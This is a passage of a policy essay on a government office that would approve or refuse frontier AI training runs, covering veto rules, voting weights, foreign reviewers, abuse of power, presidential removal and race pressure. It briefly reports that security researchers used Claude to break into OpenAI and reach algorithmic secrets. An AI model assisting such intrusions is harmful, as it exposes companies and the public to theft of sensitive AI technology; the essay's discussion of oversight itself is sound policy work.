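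A rule that lets any one state block a training run protects a state that sees a danger the others have missed. It also lets a state hold up a run for its own reasons, such as helping a company at home. Requiring a written technical reason, signed by an engineer, would make that harder. If the others still disagreed after a set time, the director could decide, as at Naval Reactors, while any state kept the right to halt work in its own territory. During the Cold War, American Thor missiles in Britain needed an officer from each country to launch. That arrangement handled deadlock simply, because an unlaunched missile does no harm. Deadlock over a training run would waste money and might lose a lead, but stopping the run is also the safer outcome.

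Weighting votes by investment would settle disputes faster. The 11 countries that founded the satellite organization Intelsat in 1964 did this, and the American member began with 61 percent of the votes, though important decisions also needed the support of some other members. A country that supplied most of the chips would probably ask for similar terms. Its engineers could then reject other countries' training runs and approve their own over almost any objection.

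Countries would find it easier to let foreign reviewers see secret work than to share its results. Reviewers could work at the training site, run tests on the machines there, and take home only their notes. Countries would still worry that visiting engineers would remember the methods. The United States needed a separate agreement before it could share naval reactor information with Australia, one of its closest allies. A project that included China would need far more caution, and might have to begin with checks on containment and shutdown, which reveal less about how a model works.

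### Power, mistakes and rivals

An office that can stop any frontier run would have great power over an important industry. A president could use it to punish a company that had displeased him or to favor one in which the government held shares. A project that also trained the models would be more dangerous. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and colleagues at the research group Forethought tentatively concluded that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

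The best answer to the concern that one office would hold too much power is to let it refuse training plans but not build models itself. Naval headquarters can also direct a contractor to do something else, but an AI office could work without that power and without any say over what a model is for. A few executives already decide what to train, and they answer to shareholders. A public office could publish its refusals, with the dangerous details removed, and a court could check that it had followed its own rules.

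Protecting the director from the president is harder. The three main bills put their regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. In a 2020 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from removing an agency's single director at will. The naval model may survive that ruling because the director works under two secretaries who can jointly end the director's term. But the president can tell both secretaries what to do, so the arrangement mostly makes removal slower and more embarrassing.

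If the engineers in a single office misunderstood a new danger, they would approve it at all five companies, whereas one of five separate reviews might catch it. The office could employ independent testers, as the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would, and still make the approval decision itself. Stronger state laws would provide another check, since none of the three bills would override them. California's latest proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories, according to Hashim and colleagues. Liability would also help if approval didn't excuse the company, although Khan points out that OpenAI's federal blueprint states liability as a single principle that someone still has to turn into a workable standard.

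The office would also attract spies. In September, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that security researchers had used Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. An office holding copies of five companies' weights would be a better target than any one of the companies, so it should keep only letters and test results and leave the weights with the companies.

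The most influential objection in Washington is that rivals would not wait. President Trump answered the companies' calls for a slowdown in September with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Slow reviews could add 66 weeks to a run, which might be longer than a company's lead. A resident team that answered within a week would reduce the delay to six weeks.

Even six weeks may seem too long to a country that believes it is only a few months ahead. The strongest reply is that the leaders of all the major American AI companies asked for a slower pace, according to Hashim and colleagues, and each would find it easier to wait if the others had to wait too. A national office can require this only of companies within its reach. To cover companies abroad, it would need an agreement with their governments. Until then, the director would have to weigh the danger of each run against the chance that someone else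 was about to start the same run without seeking approval.
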